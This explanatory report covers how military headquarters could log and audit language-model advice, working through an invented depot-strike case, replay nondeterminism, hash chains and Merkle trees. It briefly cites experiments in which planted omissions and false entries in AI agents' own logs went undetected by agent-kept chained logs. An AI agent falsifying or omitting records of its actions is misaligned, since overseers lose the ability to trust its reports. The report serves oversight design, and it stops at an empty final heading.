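# Logging and Auditing Language-Model Advice in Military Decisions

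## How language models advise commanders, and who investigates afterwards

Military headquarters now use language models, AI systems that produce text in response to text, to summarise intelligence, draft plans and help choose targets. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini are well-known language models. In headquarters, the models serve as decision-support tools, meaning software that informs or recommends a decision that a person then makes. When the decision turns out badly, or when a unit wants to learn from it, someone has to find out what the staff asked the model, what it produced, and what happened to that text before anyone acted on it. Memories and finished documents are poor evidence of this, so there are proposals for the software to record the exchange as it happens.

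### What a model does in a headquarters

A language model writes by predicting, one fragment of a word at a time, what should follow the text it already has. What the user types or attaches is the prompt, and the text the model returns is the output. The surrounding software usually adds standing instructions that the user may never see and the earlier turns of the conversation. It often also adds passages that a search step has pulled from a document store (retrieval-augmented generation). The prompt and these additions make up the context. Two officers who type the same question can get different answers because their contexts differ. One officer can also get different answers on successive tries, since most systems choose each fragment with some randomness.

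Much headquarters work consists of condensing information. An intelligence section may hold dozens of reports about one bridge or one brigade, and an officer can give them to a language model and ask for a one-page summary. A model can also draft staff estimates, which judge how the situation affects the mission, and courses of action, which are possible ways to carry out the mission, with forces, timing and routes. It can list objections to a draft that a human wrote, or rank targets or plans by given criteria.

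In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) reviewed a sample of mostly American decision-support tools and sorted their proposed tasks into situational awareness, planning and execution, and prediction. Vendors' products often fit more than one category. Probasco and colleagues were troubled that language models had no clear limit on their tasks. Early demonstrations showed something like an all-purpose "battle buddy" that would identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, generate courses of action and send commands to an uncrewed vehicle. They argued that a conversational interface encourages operators to think of the system as a human companion and to use it for tasks that nobody has tested.

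They were also wary of prediction, citing research that found few tactical or operational models have ever been adequately validated unless they rest on physics. The same concern applies to ranking, because a ranked list of plans contains a forecast of how each would turn out, though the reader may see only the order.

Logging matters more for chat tools than for older software, in large part because a chat tool accepts any question in any wording. A program that calculates what a sniper can see from a given hilltop takes a few fixed inputs, so an investigator who knows the hilltop can run it again. With a chat tool, nobody can say afterwards what advice the staff received unless the actual words were recorded.

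### GenAI.mil and the Maven Smart System

The US Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War, runs two systems that show the range of language-model use. One, GenAI.mil, is a portal for everyday staff work on unclassified networks. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reports that the department introduced it in December 2025 for service members, civilian employees and contractors. It offers Google's Gemini and, since August 2026, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT. The military edition of ChatGPT can handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, according to Oliverio (2026), in *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*.

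Some of the work is routine paperwork that has consequences, such as the reports to Congress that Pentagon officials say they generate with AI (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). Field units also use the portal. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes a team that is reworking procedures in the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps. Some offices now require staff to use the tool. One official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that staff who have not run a product through AI at least once "don't get to come into my office."

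Two published counts of GenAI.mil users disagree, though both exceed half of the Defense Department's 3 million personnel. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said in September 2026 that 1.7 million personnel had used the system, about half a million of them nearly every day. That same week Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, attributed that higher figure to another senior official. One week's users cannot outnumber everyone who has ever used the system, so Mazol may have been quoting an older total, or the two officials may have been counting different things.

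CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) relayed an official count from May of more than 57 million prompts from 1.3 million users, who had also uploaded 6.9 million documents. That is roughly 44 prompts per user in about five months. A June announcement, the Chief Digital and AI Office's *CDAO Transitions GAMECHANGER Policy Search Capabilities to GenAI.mil* (2026), gave only "tens of millions" of prompts. GenAI.mil also keeps persistent chat histories, so some kind of record already exists, but an investigator may not be able to rely on it. One official complained to Vincent that GenAI.mil does not work inside an email inbox. When a tool is separate like that, users have to copy its text into other programs, and its chat history will not show what they change there.

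Palantir's Maven Smart System is used much closer to the fighting. It began in 2017 as a project to sort drone footage with computer vision. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes what the system could do by the time of the US campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. It combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. Commanders can ask it for lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and have it rank them by strategic importance. It identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike and generates courses of action that cover the direction of attack and the munitions. After a strike, it can review the damage reports and produce a new target list, all within minutes.

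Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that Maven's user base doubled during the war, from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 by September. Officials credit it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, reports a claim by Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and that one person with AI can now do it in four hours. Sankar has a commercial interest in the product. He also insists that AI does not pick the targets.

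An investigator could once have interviewed fifty planners, each of whom remembered part of the reasoning. If one planner with a language model can do roughly the same work, much of what those fifty would have said to each other exists only in the planner's exchange with the model, if anyone kept it. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes former officials who think that the systems largely did what their makers programmed them to do and that the humans behind them may be unable to keep up.

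Consolidation could at least make the record easier to assemble. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems. A single system that handles a target from detection to strike could keep the history that used to be scattered across all of them in one place.

Maven's language model has changed. Palantir's platform incorporated Anthropic's Claude in late 2024. Anthropic then insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon demanded a tool available for "all lawful purposes". In February 2026, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months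 ago". By early October, the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report in Prensa Libre.

According to Sankar, in Stan, the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google and open-weight ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and the users who build an application choose its model. Two applications in one headquarters may therefore run on different models, and an application may have switched models between one strike and the next. The companies may not be able to say what part their models played. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know what role Claude had played in the February strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

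The division between an unclassified chatbot and a classified targeting system is also temporary. Mazol said the department will put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks and into its special access programs, which are the most tightly restricted.

### An invented example: the depot

The case that follows is invented. It describes no real unit, system or strike, and it is deliberately small.

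A planner asks a language model to summarise the intelligence on a depot. The model draws on four sources, and its output includes a warning that two of them repeat the same report. The planner deletes the warning to save space and puts the rest of the summary into an estimate. The commander opens the estimate and approves it 90 seconds later.

The model's output in this scenario was sound, and nobody lied or broke into anything. But the four apparent sources amount to at most three independent ones, and the text the commander approved no longer included that fact. Anyone who later reads only the approved estimate will see a confident, signed summary and won't learn that the sources overlap.

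### Log, audit trail, traceability, auditability, reconstruction

People use these five words loosely, often as synonyms, and the differences matter when someone promises that a system "logs everything".

A log is a time-ordered record of events that a system keeps automatically. In the depot case, the chat tool might store the planner's prompt and the model's output, with the time of each. That record is a log even if the tool stores nothing else and the planner can erase it.

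An audit trail is a log complete and protected enough for an outsider to check who did what, and when. The chat tool's log isn't one because it doesn't record the deletion, which happened later, perhaps in a word processor. The headquarters would need a record that also covers the edit and the approval, and that neither the planner nor the commander can secretly change.

Traceability is the ability to follow a result back to its sources, its model and the people who handled it. The approved estimate is traceable if an officer can start from one sentence and find the model that wrote that sentence, the planner who kept it and the four source documents behind it.

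Auditability means that an authorised outsider can examine the trail and test it. For example, an inspector from another command might open the stored sources and check whether two of them repeat the same report. If only the headquarters' own administrators can open the files, its staff may still be able to trace the estimate, but the outsider has to take their word for it.

Reconstruction means establishing afterwards what people asked, saw, changed and approved, and in what order. For the depot, it would show the request, the output with its warning, the deletion, the opening, and the approval after 90 seconds. Investigators reconstructed decisions from witnesses, message traffic and notes long before there were logs. A log improves one of these sources, and investigators will keep using all of them.

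### Who investigates, and what they want to know

An after-action inquiry is any later examination of a military decision. Bodies with very different purposes conduct these inquiries, and several may examine the same event. American inquiries are the most relevant here because GenAI.mil and Maven are American systems.

- A lessons review is the mildest. The unit itself asks what it meant to happen, what did happen, and what to do differently. For the depot it would want to know whether planners often cut source warnings, and whether the estimate's format leaves room for them. It has little need of names.
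- A safety board examines accidents, such as an aircraft crash or an explosion in a munitions store, in order to prevent the next one. US safety investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, and the services keep this work apart from discipline so that people will admit mistakes. A board would probably not take up the depot approval unless an accident followed from it. If it did, it would ask why the procedure let the warning disappear.
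- In a command investigation, a commander appoints an officer to establish facts and usually to recommend action. The Army does this under its Regulation 15-6. Here names matter. The investigating officer would ask who deleted the warning, whether any standing order required the planner to keep it, and what the commander knew at the moment of approval. The findings can end a career.
- Criminal investigators, such as the Army's Criminal Investigation Division or the Naval Criminal Investigative Service, ask whether a particular person committed an offence. That usually turns on state of mind as well as conduct. A planner who cut a line to save space and a planner who cut it to mislead the commander have made the same edit. A court-martial needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, so investigators would also have to show that the person at the keyboard was the person whose account the log names.
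- An inspector general looks at how an organisation works, as well as at complaints against individuals. The Defense Department has one by statute and the services have their own. One depot might interest such an office less than a thousand estimates: how often do staffs remove warnings, how long do commanders spend reading, and does practice match the policy that the department has announced?
- Congress wants to know whether it should change the law or the budget, and whether officials have told it the truth. Its committees can hold hearings, issue subpoenas and ask the Government Accountability Office to examine a programme. A committee might start from the depot and end by asking what the department bought, and what the contract required the supplier to record.
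- International fact-finders, for example a commission of inquiry that the United Nations Human Rights Council has set up, ask whether a party to the conflict violated international law. One rule they apply is the duty of those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. The deleted warning bears directly on that duty. These commissions generally cannot compel a state to hand anything over, and they often work from satellite images, weapon fragments and survivors' accounts, so the inquiry with perhaps the most pointed question about the depot is also the one least likely to see the log.

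## What a log has to contain, and how it is protected from alteration

Anyone investigating the depot would first want the sequence of events between the planner's request and the commander's approval. A log can provide it only if someone decided in advance what the software should store. The log also needs protection from alteration, because the people whose conduct it describes often work in the headquarters that keeps it.

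### The fields, and the questions they answer

A log entry should name the user and the user's role. From an account name alone, an investigator cannot tell whether a trained targeting officer or a clerk covering the night shift wrote the request, and if the account is shared, the name does not even identify one person. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical firm that uses an AI agent, a language model that can act through other software, to send email. The firm's mail gateway shows four messages with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's own log lists three. People can also use that account, so the records do not show who sent the fourth message. A watch-floor terminal that stays logged in all day would create the same uncertainty.

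Each event also needs its own timestamp. Without separate timestamps for opening and approving the estimate, nobody could tell that the depot's commander took 90 seconds to approve it, or whether a late report arrived before or after the decision.

If the log gives only a product name, such as Maven, an investigator cannot tell which model gave the advice, because the product has used several. The log therefore needs the exact model version and its settings, including the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words, and the seed, the number that starts the random draws. Even an accurate version label can mislead, because the software that serves the model can also affect its answers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a rough test of tool calling in which some companies serving the open-weight model Kimi K2 reached only 61 to 72% similarity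 to a reference version. It also mentions a fault in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. It therefore makes sense for the log to identify the serving software as well as the model.

The log should include the administrator's standing instructions to the model, because the user may never see them. If those instructions limit every summary to 150 words and exclude caveats, an investigator who doesn't have them may blame the planner for a missing warning when the instructions caused the omission. The log also has to record the prompt word for word. "Summarise the intelligence on the depot" and "Summarise the evidence that the depot stores rockets" are likely to produce different answers, and a later paraphrase may not show which one the planner typed.

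Retrieved documents are harder to log because they can change. An agency may correct or withdraw a report a week after the model used it. If the log holds only a link, an investigator who opens the corrected version cannot tell whether the model misread its source or accurately summarised a bad one. The log needs a copy of the text as the model retrieved it, or a fingerprint of that text plus an archive that keeps old versions. The design for logging AI agents in *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses fingerprints for this. For each tool call, which is a request the model makes to another program, it also separately records what the model proposed, what the program actually ran, and what came back. Without these separate records, an investigator could not tell whether a wrong grid reference in a target list came from the model or the map database.

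The full output records what the model advised but not what anyone read, because software can fold a long answer behind a "show more" button or push a warning below the bottom of the screen. Bindschaedler and colleagues store the approval prompt as the approver saw it, and the same approach would suit the planner's screen. Without a record of the display, nobody can tell whether the planner ignored a warning or was never shown it.

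For each human edit, the log should record the words added or removed, who made the change, and when. An investigator with only the final text cannot tell the model's sentences from the planner's, or find out who removed something. The log should also list everyone who received the result and which version they received. Otherwise, if an estimate turns out to be flawed, a neighbouring unit may still be planning from it without anyone knowing to warn it.

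Finally, an approval should point to the exact text the approver had open. If it points only to a file name, the commander can later say that a sentence was not there at the time, and nobody can check. Zhao's invented firm handles this well for one email. A separate server records that a named user approved sending a particular file, identified by its fingerprint, and four seconds later the mail gateway delivers a file with the same fingerprint. For another email, the only trace of approval is a click on "confirm" in the agent's own chat window. Zhao treats that click as evidence only that an event occurred under someone's account.

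### The depot log

With those fields in place, the log of the depot case would contain six entries. The times are invented.

| Entry | Time | Who or what | Event | In a log of prompts and outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:05 | Planner | Asks for a summary of the intelligence on the depot | Yes |
| 2 | 09:14:07 | Search step | Retrieves sources A, B, C and D | No |
| 3 | 09:14:21 | Model | Returns a summary, with a warning that B and D repeat the same report | Yes |
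| 4 | 09:21:40 | Planner | Deletes the warning and puts the rest into the estimate | No |
| 5 | 10:02:10 | Commander | Opens the estimate | No |
| 6 | 10:03:40 | Commander | Approves the estimate | No |

A log of prompts and outputs contains entries 1 and 3. Both are accurate, and together they suggest that the headquarters knew about the overlap and that the commander accepted it. An investigator who also has the approved estimate can compare it with the log and see that the warning was cut, but cannot tell who cut it, when, or whether the commander ever saw the original.

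The word processor's change history may not help either. If the planner cut the warning before pasting, the history starts with the shortened text. An auditor has to compare the model's output with the approved version, across at least two programs. One way to do this is to give the task an identifier that the chat tool, the word processor and the approval system all record in their log entries. Zhao's case includes an email whose log entry lacks such an identifier, from an hour for which the approval server's log was lost in a storage migration. The verdict on that email is "undecidable". Copying and pasting by hand would make a great deal of staff work undecidable too, so the word processor probably has to accept model text directly and record its source.

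### Published designs

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) offers a general design with three layers, called capture, store and use. In the capture layer, small pieces of code attached to the training, deployment and serving software write an entry for each event. People add entries when they approve something, waive a control or attest to a fact, and they name an owner and give a reason each time. The store layer appends the entries to a protected file. The use layer lets an auditor check that nobody has altered the file, filter it by model or deployment, and export the relevant part. Every entry has an identifier, a time, an actor, an event type, the system, model, dataset and deployment concerned, and free space for details. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian released a small Python library to show that a team can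 add all this to existing software with little work.

The design is strongest on the history of the model itself. An investigator could find out which version was running on a given day, what standing instructions it had, and who had authorised it. The design is weaker on what happens at the depot. Its approvals are for datasets, models or wider rollouts, and its list of events doesn't include a commander signing an estimate or a planner editing an output. This is a little odd, because one of the paper's own scenarios needs such a record. In that scenario, a hospital finds that patients' follow-up care was delayed after clinicians used a model to draft visit notes, and its reviewers want to know how often the clinicians accepted the drafts with minimal edits.

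To protect privacy, the library's serving component also keeps only fingerprints of each request and response by default, with an optional short preview. A fingerprint can confirm a copy of the output that someone else kept, but it cannot be used to recover the deleted warning. A headquarters could fix both gaps, since the design lets each sector add required fields. A military version might require the full text and an edit entry before it accepts an approval.

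International guidance on AI agents, which grew out of a scientific meeting in Singapore in May 2026, divides responsibility for logging by role. Developers should build logging that captures inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs and outcomes, and should let users inspect what an agent did for them. The organisation that deploys the agent should adapt the logging to its own operations, protect it from tampering and connect it to alerts. When several agents work together, the operator of the coordinating software must keep their audit trails coherent. The guidance also cites a warning from Google that logs become targets because they collect sensitive inputs in one place.

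Under this guidance, developers should also log the model's written reasoning, including the plans it rejected and how retrieved information affected its choices. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out because, they argue, its form varies between providers and versions, it raises privacy and intellectual-property problems, and suppliers' contracts may forbid keeping it. It is also unclear whether the reasoning is reliable evidence of why a model answered as it did. The disagreement matters little for the depot, since the model's reasoning would not include the planner's edit anyway.

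### Why running the model again is a poor substitute

The log has to store the model's output even if it also holds the whole context. An investigator could try to recover the output by running the same model again on the same context, which is called replay, but replay fails too often to rely on.

One cause of failure is that most systems deliberately use some randomness to choose each token, or fragment of text. If the token that opens the depot warning has a 70% chance, about three runs in ten will choose a different token there, and some of those may contain no warning. Recording the seed should make the random choices repeat, but it may not on commercial services. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, used services that accepted a seed and still returned different text on repeated calls. The model's verdict on the note stayed the same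 in all four probes, so the substance of an answer may vary less than its wording.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, because the software then always takes the most likely token. Outputs still differ because of rounding. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because the 0.1 is rounded away in the first step. If it subtracts first, it gets 0.1. Generating a single token takes a vast number of additions, and their order can depend on how many other users' requests the server is processing in the same batch. A planner's summary can therefore change with the number of requests from other offices.

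Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, measured the effect. The lab asked the model Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab made the order of the arithmetic independent of the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. On a smaller model, this change increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 55, or 42 after some tuning.

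Changing the hardware has a similar effect. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With one model and a set of mathematics problems, more than 90% of the answers diverged at some point between set-ups when the computer used BF16, a common 16-bit number format, compared with 2.2% when it used 32-bit numbers. Models that reason at length were affected most, and the accuracy of one varied by up to 9% between set-ups. Using 32-bit numbers throughout doubles both memory use and running time, but the paper's mixed method kept divergence below 3.4% with a third less memory than the full 32-bit version.

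Exact replay is possible under controlled conditions. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that every result matched to the last bit in 10,000 runs on two machines with Nvidia H100 chips. Results from the older A100 chip differed slightly, so exact replay may require the same kind of hardware. *CoRun* (2026) got identical text on three models whether a prompt ran alone or in a batch of 32, but it tested only eight tokens per answer, far too few to show whether a one-page summary would match. Length matters because two runs often agree for hundreds of tokens but usually diverge after the first mismatch, as Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-42*.

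Gond and colleagues also show why few services offer exact replay by default. In their test, a server handling 11 requests at once produced 931 tokens a second. When one of those requests needed a repeatable answer, the usual method slowed all of them, and output fell to about 415 tokens a second. Their own system rechecks short stretches of text using a fixed order of arithmetic and redoes any that differ, so the extra computation is mostly limited to the requests that need it. They list auditing among the uses. A headquarters could turn on such a mode for targeting but not for routine paperwork.

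None of this helps if the model is no longer available. The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products by October 2026, so an officer looking into a strike from February may have no access to the version of Claude running then. The department can itself archive an open-weight model such as Nemotron, but for a closed model it would need a contract requiring the supplier to keep retired versions usable. The data also changes. A search rerun today returns today's documents, and Maven's picture of the battlefield is different within minutes.

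Replay is still useful for checking the rest of the log. Karvonen and colleagues found that when two systems use the same model and the same seed, over 98% of tokens match despite the rounding. An investigator with a trusted copy of the model can feed it the logged context and output and test, token by token, whether that model would have chosen those words. In their experiments, 300 tokens were enough to distinguish the stated model from a heavily compressed version almost without error. The test needs the stored output. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) reaches a similar position. The hazard-analysis tool it describes records the model, temperature and seed of every run, but relies on fingerprints of what it sent and received because suppliers do not guarantee identical text.

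### Hashes, chains and trees

Those fingerprints are hashes, numbers of fixed length that a hash function computes from any text. SHA-256, which Ojewale and colleagues use, produces 32 bytes, usually written as 64 characters. The same text always produces the same hash, changing one comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second text that matches a given hash.

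Storing a hash beside each log entry does not protect much, since anyone who can alter the entry can also replace its hash. The usual remedy is a chain, in which each hash covers the previous one:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function, h(i) is the hash stored with entry i, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Every hash therefore depends on all the entries before it.

A toy hash function simple enough to check by hand shows what happens when someone alters an entry. The function multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number of words in the new entry, and keeps the last two digits. The starting hash is 0. Suppose the planner later removes from entry 4 of the depot log the 18 words that record the deleted warning.

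| Entry | Words | Original hash | Hash after the alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 30 | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | 240 | 38 | 38 |
| 4 | 65, cut to 47 | 31 | 13 |
| 5 | 9 | 26 | 00 |
| 6 | 11 | 93 | 11 |

An inspector who recomputes the chain gets 13 for entry 4, where the log still has 31, and knows that something changed. If the planner replaces the 31 with 13, entry 5 no longer fits, because its hash came from the old value. Repairing entry 5 breaks entry 6. A planner who repairs that one too has a log that is consistent from beginning to end, and the only thing that can expose the forgery is a copy of the old final hash, 93, in someone else's hands. A headquarters should for this reason send its latest hash at regular intervals to an office it does not control, such as an inspector general's. (The toy function would miss a change that kept the word count the same. SHA-256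 would not.)

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a working hash chain by editing and deleting entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The chain detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed both changes to the final entry because no later hash covered that entry. Adding a Merkle tree made those changes detectable too.

A Merkle tree reduces a log to a single hash, called the root. The software hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. To prove that entry 4 belongs to a log of eight entries, the keeper provides the entry and three hashes: that of entry 3, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The inspector hashes entry 4, combines the result with the three hashes in order, and checks that the final hash equals the root. Each doubling of the log adds only one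 hash to the proof. For 57 million entries, about the number of prompts that GenAI.mil had received by May, 26 hashes (832 bytes) are enough, because 2²⁶ is about 67 million. *Right to History* (2026) cites an earlier design that needed about 3 kilobytes for 80 million events.

The inspector can do this without reading any other entry. A tree can also prove that today's log contains everything in last month's, with only additions since. Web browsers already rely on this method to monitor the certificates that identify websites. Under that system's standard, IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), anyone with a signed receipt from a log can later demand proof that the entry is there, and a log that cannot supply it has evidently malfunctioned.

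### What an intact chain can miss

A chain protects only the entries it contains. In Zhao's case of the four emails, the agent's log has only three entries, yet it carries a valid signature and passes every check. Zhao also reports an experiment in which other researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries in the logs of AI agents. A log kept outside the agent's software exposed all 28, while a chained log kept by that software exposed none.

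The remedy is a second record that the first party does not write. For the depot, this could come from a network gateway that every model request must pass through, or from the document store that holds the estimate. An auditor compares the two records and looks for events that appear in only one. But neither record will show a question that a planner asks a chatbot on a personal phone, and Bindschaedler and colleagues say they do not guarantee that their recorder captures everything.

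A hash chain preserves false entries as well as true ones. These could include an entry recorded under the wrong name because a planner used a colleague's terminal, or a planner's false statement that they read all four sources properly. If an intruder takes over the logging machine, its earlier entries stay protected as long as someone outside holds a hash, but nobody can trust the entries it writes afterwards.

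A log is hardest to protect from its own administrator. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, acknowledges that someone with enough privileges can rewrite its entire log, and that only a hash stored elsewhere would reveal the change. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly notes that when an organisation runs its own log, outsiders still have to trust the organisation. An administrator could also keep two versions, each internally consistent, and show one to the inspector general and the other to Congress. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, neither the chain nor the tree detected this. Publishing the root hashes on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite, detected it every time, at a projected cost of $2.30 per 100,000 entries.

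Bindschaedler and colleagues think a public ledger is worthwhile only when the parties have not agreed on a neutral keeper, and that a chain on write-once storage is enough for internal audit. American inquiries could probably settle on an inspector general as the keeper. A United Nations commission might not accept any American office, so a published hash would have some value there. The commission could use it to check that a file the United States chose to release matched what the headquarters had committed to at the time.

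A log can also pass every check after its text has been erased. The design in *aiAuthZ* erases the text of old entries on schedule but keeps their hashes, so the chain remains valid. An investigator who arrives after the erasure could prove that the model returned something at 09:14:21 and that nobody has altered the record, but could not read the warning.

### Storage, broken links and wrong clocks

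Text costs very little to store. If each of GenAI.mil's 57 million exchanges, including its context and output, fills 100 kilobytes, or about 40 pages, the total is 5.7 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive. At an assumed 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing it would cost $114 a month. Three copies on secure storage at ten times the price would cost about $3,400 a month. Protecting the log from alteration takes even less storage. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured 512 bytes and about 48 millionths of a second per entry, so six entries per exchange would add about 175 gigabytes and no noticeable delay.

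Images need far more storage than text. One 500-kilobyte screenshot per exchange would add 28.5 terabytes. Continuous screen video at one megabit per second takes 450 megabytes an hour, so recording GenAI.mil's half a million near-daily users for one hour a day would produce 225 terabytes daily. At the same assumed price, storing each day's recording would cost $4,500 a month for as long as the department kept it. It would be more sensible to log which passages were visible and save an image only at the moment of approval. For the drone footage behind a Maven target, the log could hold a hash and a reference, provided the footage is kept as long as the log.

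Staff time is likely to cost more than storage. Ojewale and colleagues warn that a busy system can generate millions of records, which are of little use without tools to filter them. Labelled fields make filtering much easier. In a simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues searched a plain-text log for the safety check on one action and got 79 matches, only one of which was correct. The same search on labelled fields returned only the correct match. The researchers wrote both the incident and the questions, so a real search would probably be messier.

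Field headquarters lose their connections through jamming, damage or a decision to stay silent. A local model can keep working and a local log can keep chaining its entries, but no new hash reaches anyone outside. Until the link returns, someone who controls the machine could rewrite every entry made since the last hash was sent, without detection. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept this as a limit of their system. A hash is short enough to read over a voice radio or write in a paper logbook that another unit holds, which would reduce the number of entries exposed to such rewriting. If the enemy destroys or captures the computer, an outside hash proves only that a log existed, and the contents survive only if a second machine has a copy.

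Clocks drift too, especially on machines that have been offline. Suppose the commander's laptop records the opening of the estimate and a central server records the approval. If the two clocks differ by a minute, the 90 seconds between those events may really have been 30, or two and a half minutes. When one machine records both events, the error cancels out. Otherwise the log needs regular measurements of the difference between the clocks. Numbering the entries preserves their order within one machine, even if its clock is wrong. Hashes can sometimes show the order of events on different machines. If the estimate's first entry includes the hash of the model's output, the output must have existed before that entry. Where the exact time matters, a timestamping authority can sign a hash together with the time from its own clock, but a headquarters that has lost its link cannot reach one.

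## What a log can and cannot prove about a decision

Suppose the depot's log is complete, its clocks agree, and its last hash matches the copy in the inspector general's office. The investigator can trust all six entries but still has to work out what they are evidence of. A finding such as "they had the warning" can stand for four quite different claims:

- Availability: the information existed somewhere the headquarters could reach.
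- Display: the information appeared in front of a particular person.
- Understanding: that person read it and grasped what it meant.
- Reasons: the person decided because of it, in spite of it, or on some other ground entirely.

A good log can usually settle availability and display. It is weak evidence of understanding, and it hardly reaches reasons at all.

### The four claims in the depot case

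Availability is the easiest to show. Entry 2 lists the four reports that the search step retrieved, and entry 3 contains the model's warning that B and D repeat each other, so by 09:14:21 the headquarters had a plain statement of the problem in its own system. But the log covers only what the search found. Suppose a fifth report, describing the depot as empty, sat in a document store that the search did not reach. It would not appear in the log, and an investigator who treated the log as a list of everything the staff could have known would miss it. If the log also names the stores that the software searched, the investigator knows to look in the others.

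A log can also prove what was displayed if the software recorded which passages were visible. The log then shows that the warning was on the planner's screen and that the estimate the commander opened did not contain it. This protects the commander, who would otherwise have only their own word that the estimate left out the overlap. However, the log only shows which account the text was displayed to, and an aide might have been using that account.

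The investigator has only the 90-second reading time as evidence of whether the commander understood the estimate. Adults read English prose at roughly 240 words a minute, so 90 seconds is enough for about 360 words. The commander cannot have read all of a 1,500-word estimate carefully in that sitting, but could have read every word of a 300-word one, or spent the time on the telephone. Reading times can therefore disprove a claim of careful reading but can't prove one. Even a very short reading time doesn't necessarily mean the commander was careless, since a commander who heard a full briefing at 09:45 might only need to check that the final text matched it.

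The evidence about the planner is a little better, because someone who selects a single sentence and deletes it has almost certainly looked at it. The planner may still have taken the warning for boilerplate and not worked out its implications. The best evidence that people understood a text is an action that depended on its content. If the commander had typed "Which two are the same?", that would have been better evidence of understanding than an estimate based on reading speed.

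A single log entry showing that a planner removed a caveat from an estimate is nearly useless for establishing why, because it looks the same whatever the motive. The planner's other edits are more helpful. If the planner removed a dozen caveats that morning from estimates that all had to fit on one page, it becomes more likely that the planner was just saving space. If the planner kept every other caveat, an investigator would want to ask why this one was removed.

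The software could also require a written reason for each edit and approval. That would record the reasons people were willing to write down, which may not be their actual reasons. Even honest people are poor at identifying why they made a choice. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers strongly favoured the one on the far right. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings, and none mentioned the position. A commander's typed reason, or a sworn statement a year later, could also be sincere but wrong.

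### Knowledge and responsibility

These distinctions matter because responsibility often depends on what a person knew. Suppose the depot was actually a grain store and the strike killed the people working there. If the commander knew the sources overlapped and approved the strike anyway, he or she accepted a risk deliberately. If the commander did not know, but the estimate cited two reports with the same date and nearly the same wording, a careful reader might have asked about them. If the estimate gave no hint of the problem, the fault lies with the planner or with a format that had no room for caveats. The consequences could include a prosecution, a reprimand or a new template for estimates.

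An investigator can't tell from an approved estimate alone which of these happened. The six-entry log shows that the commander did not learn of the overlap from the estimate, but the investigator still has to rule out other ways the commander could have learned of it.

Investigators can mistake what an organisation held for what a person knew. It is fair to summarise entry 3 as "the headquarters knew", but the commander did not know. Better logs make this mistake easier to make. Language models attach caveats to many answers, so a system that keeps all of them will contain, after almost any disaster, some sentence that looks like a warning. If investigators assume the commander knew everything in the system, they can no longer use knowledge to distinguish careless people from careful ones. The availability of information matters most when judging whether the organisation had a sensible way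 of getting it to the person who needed it.

### The model's written reasoning

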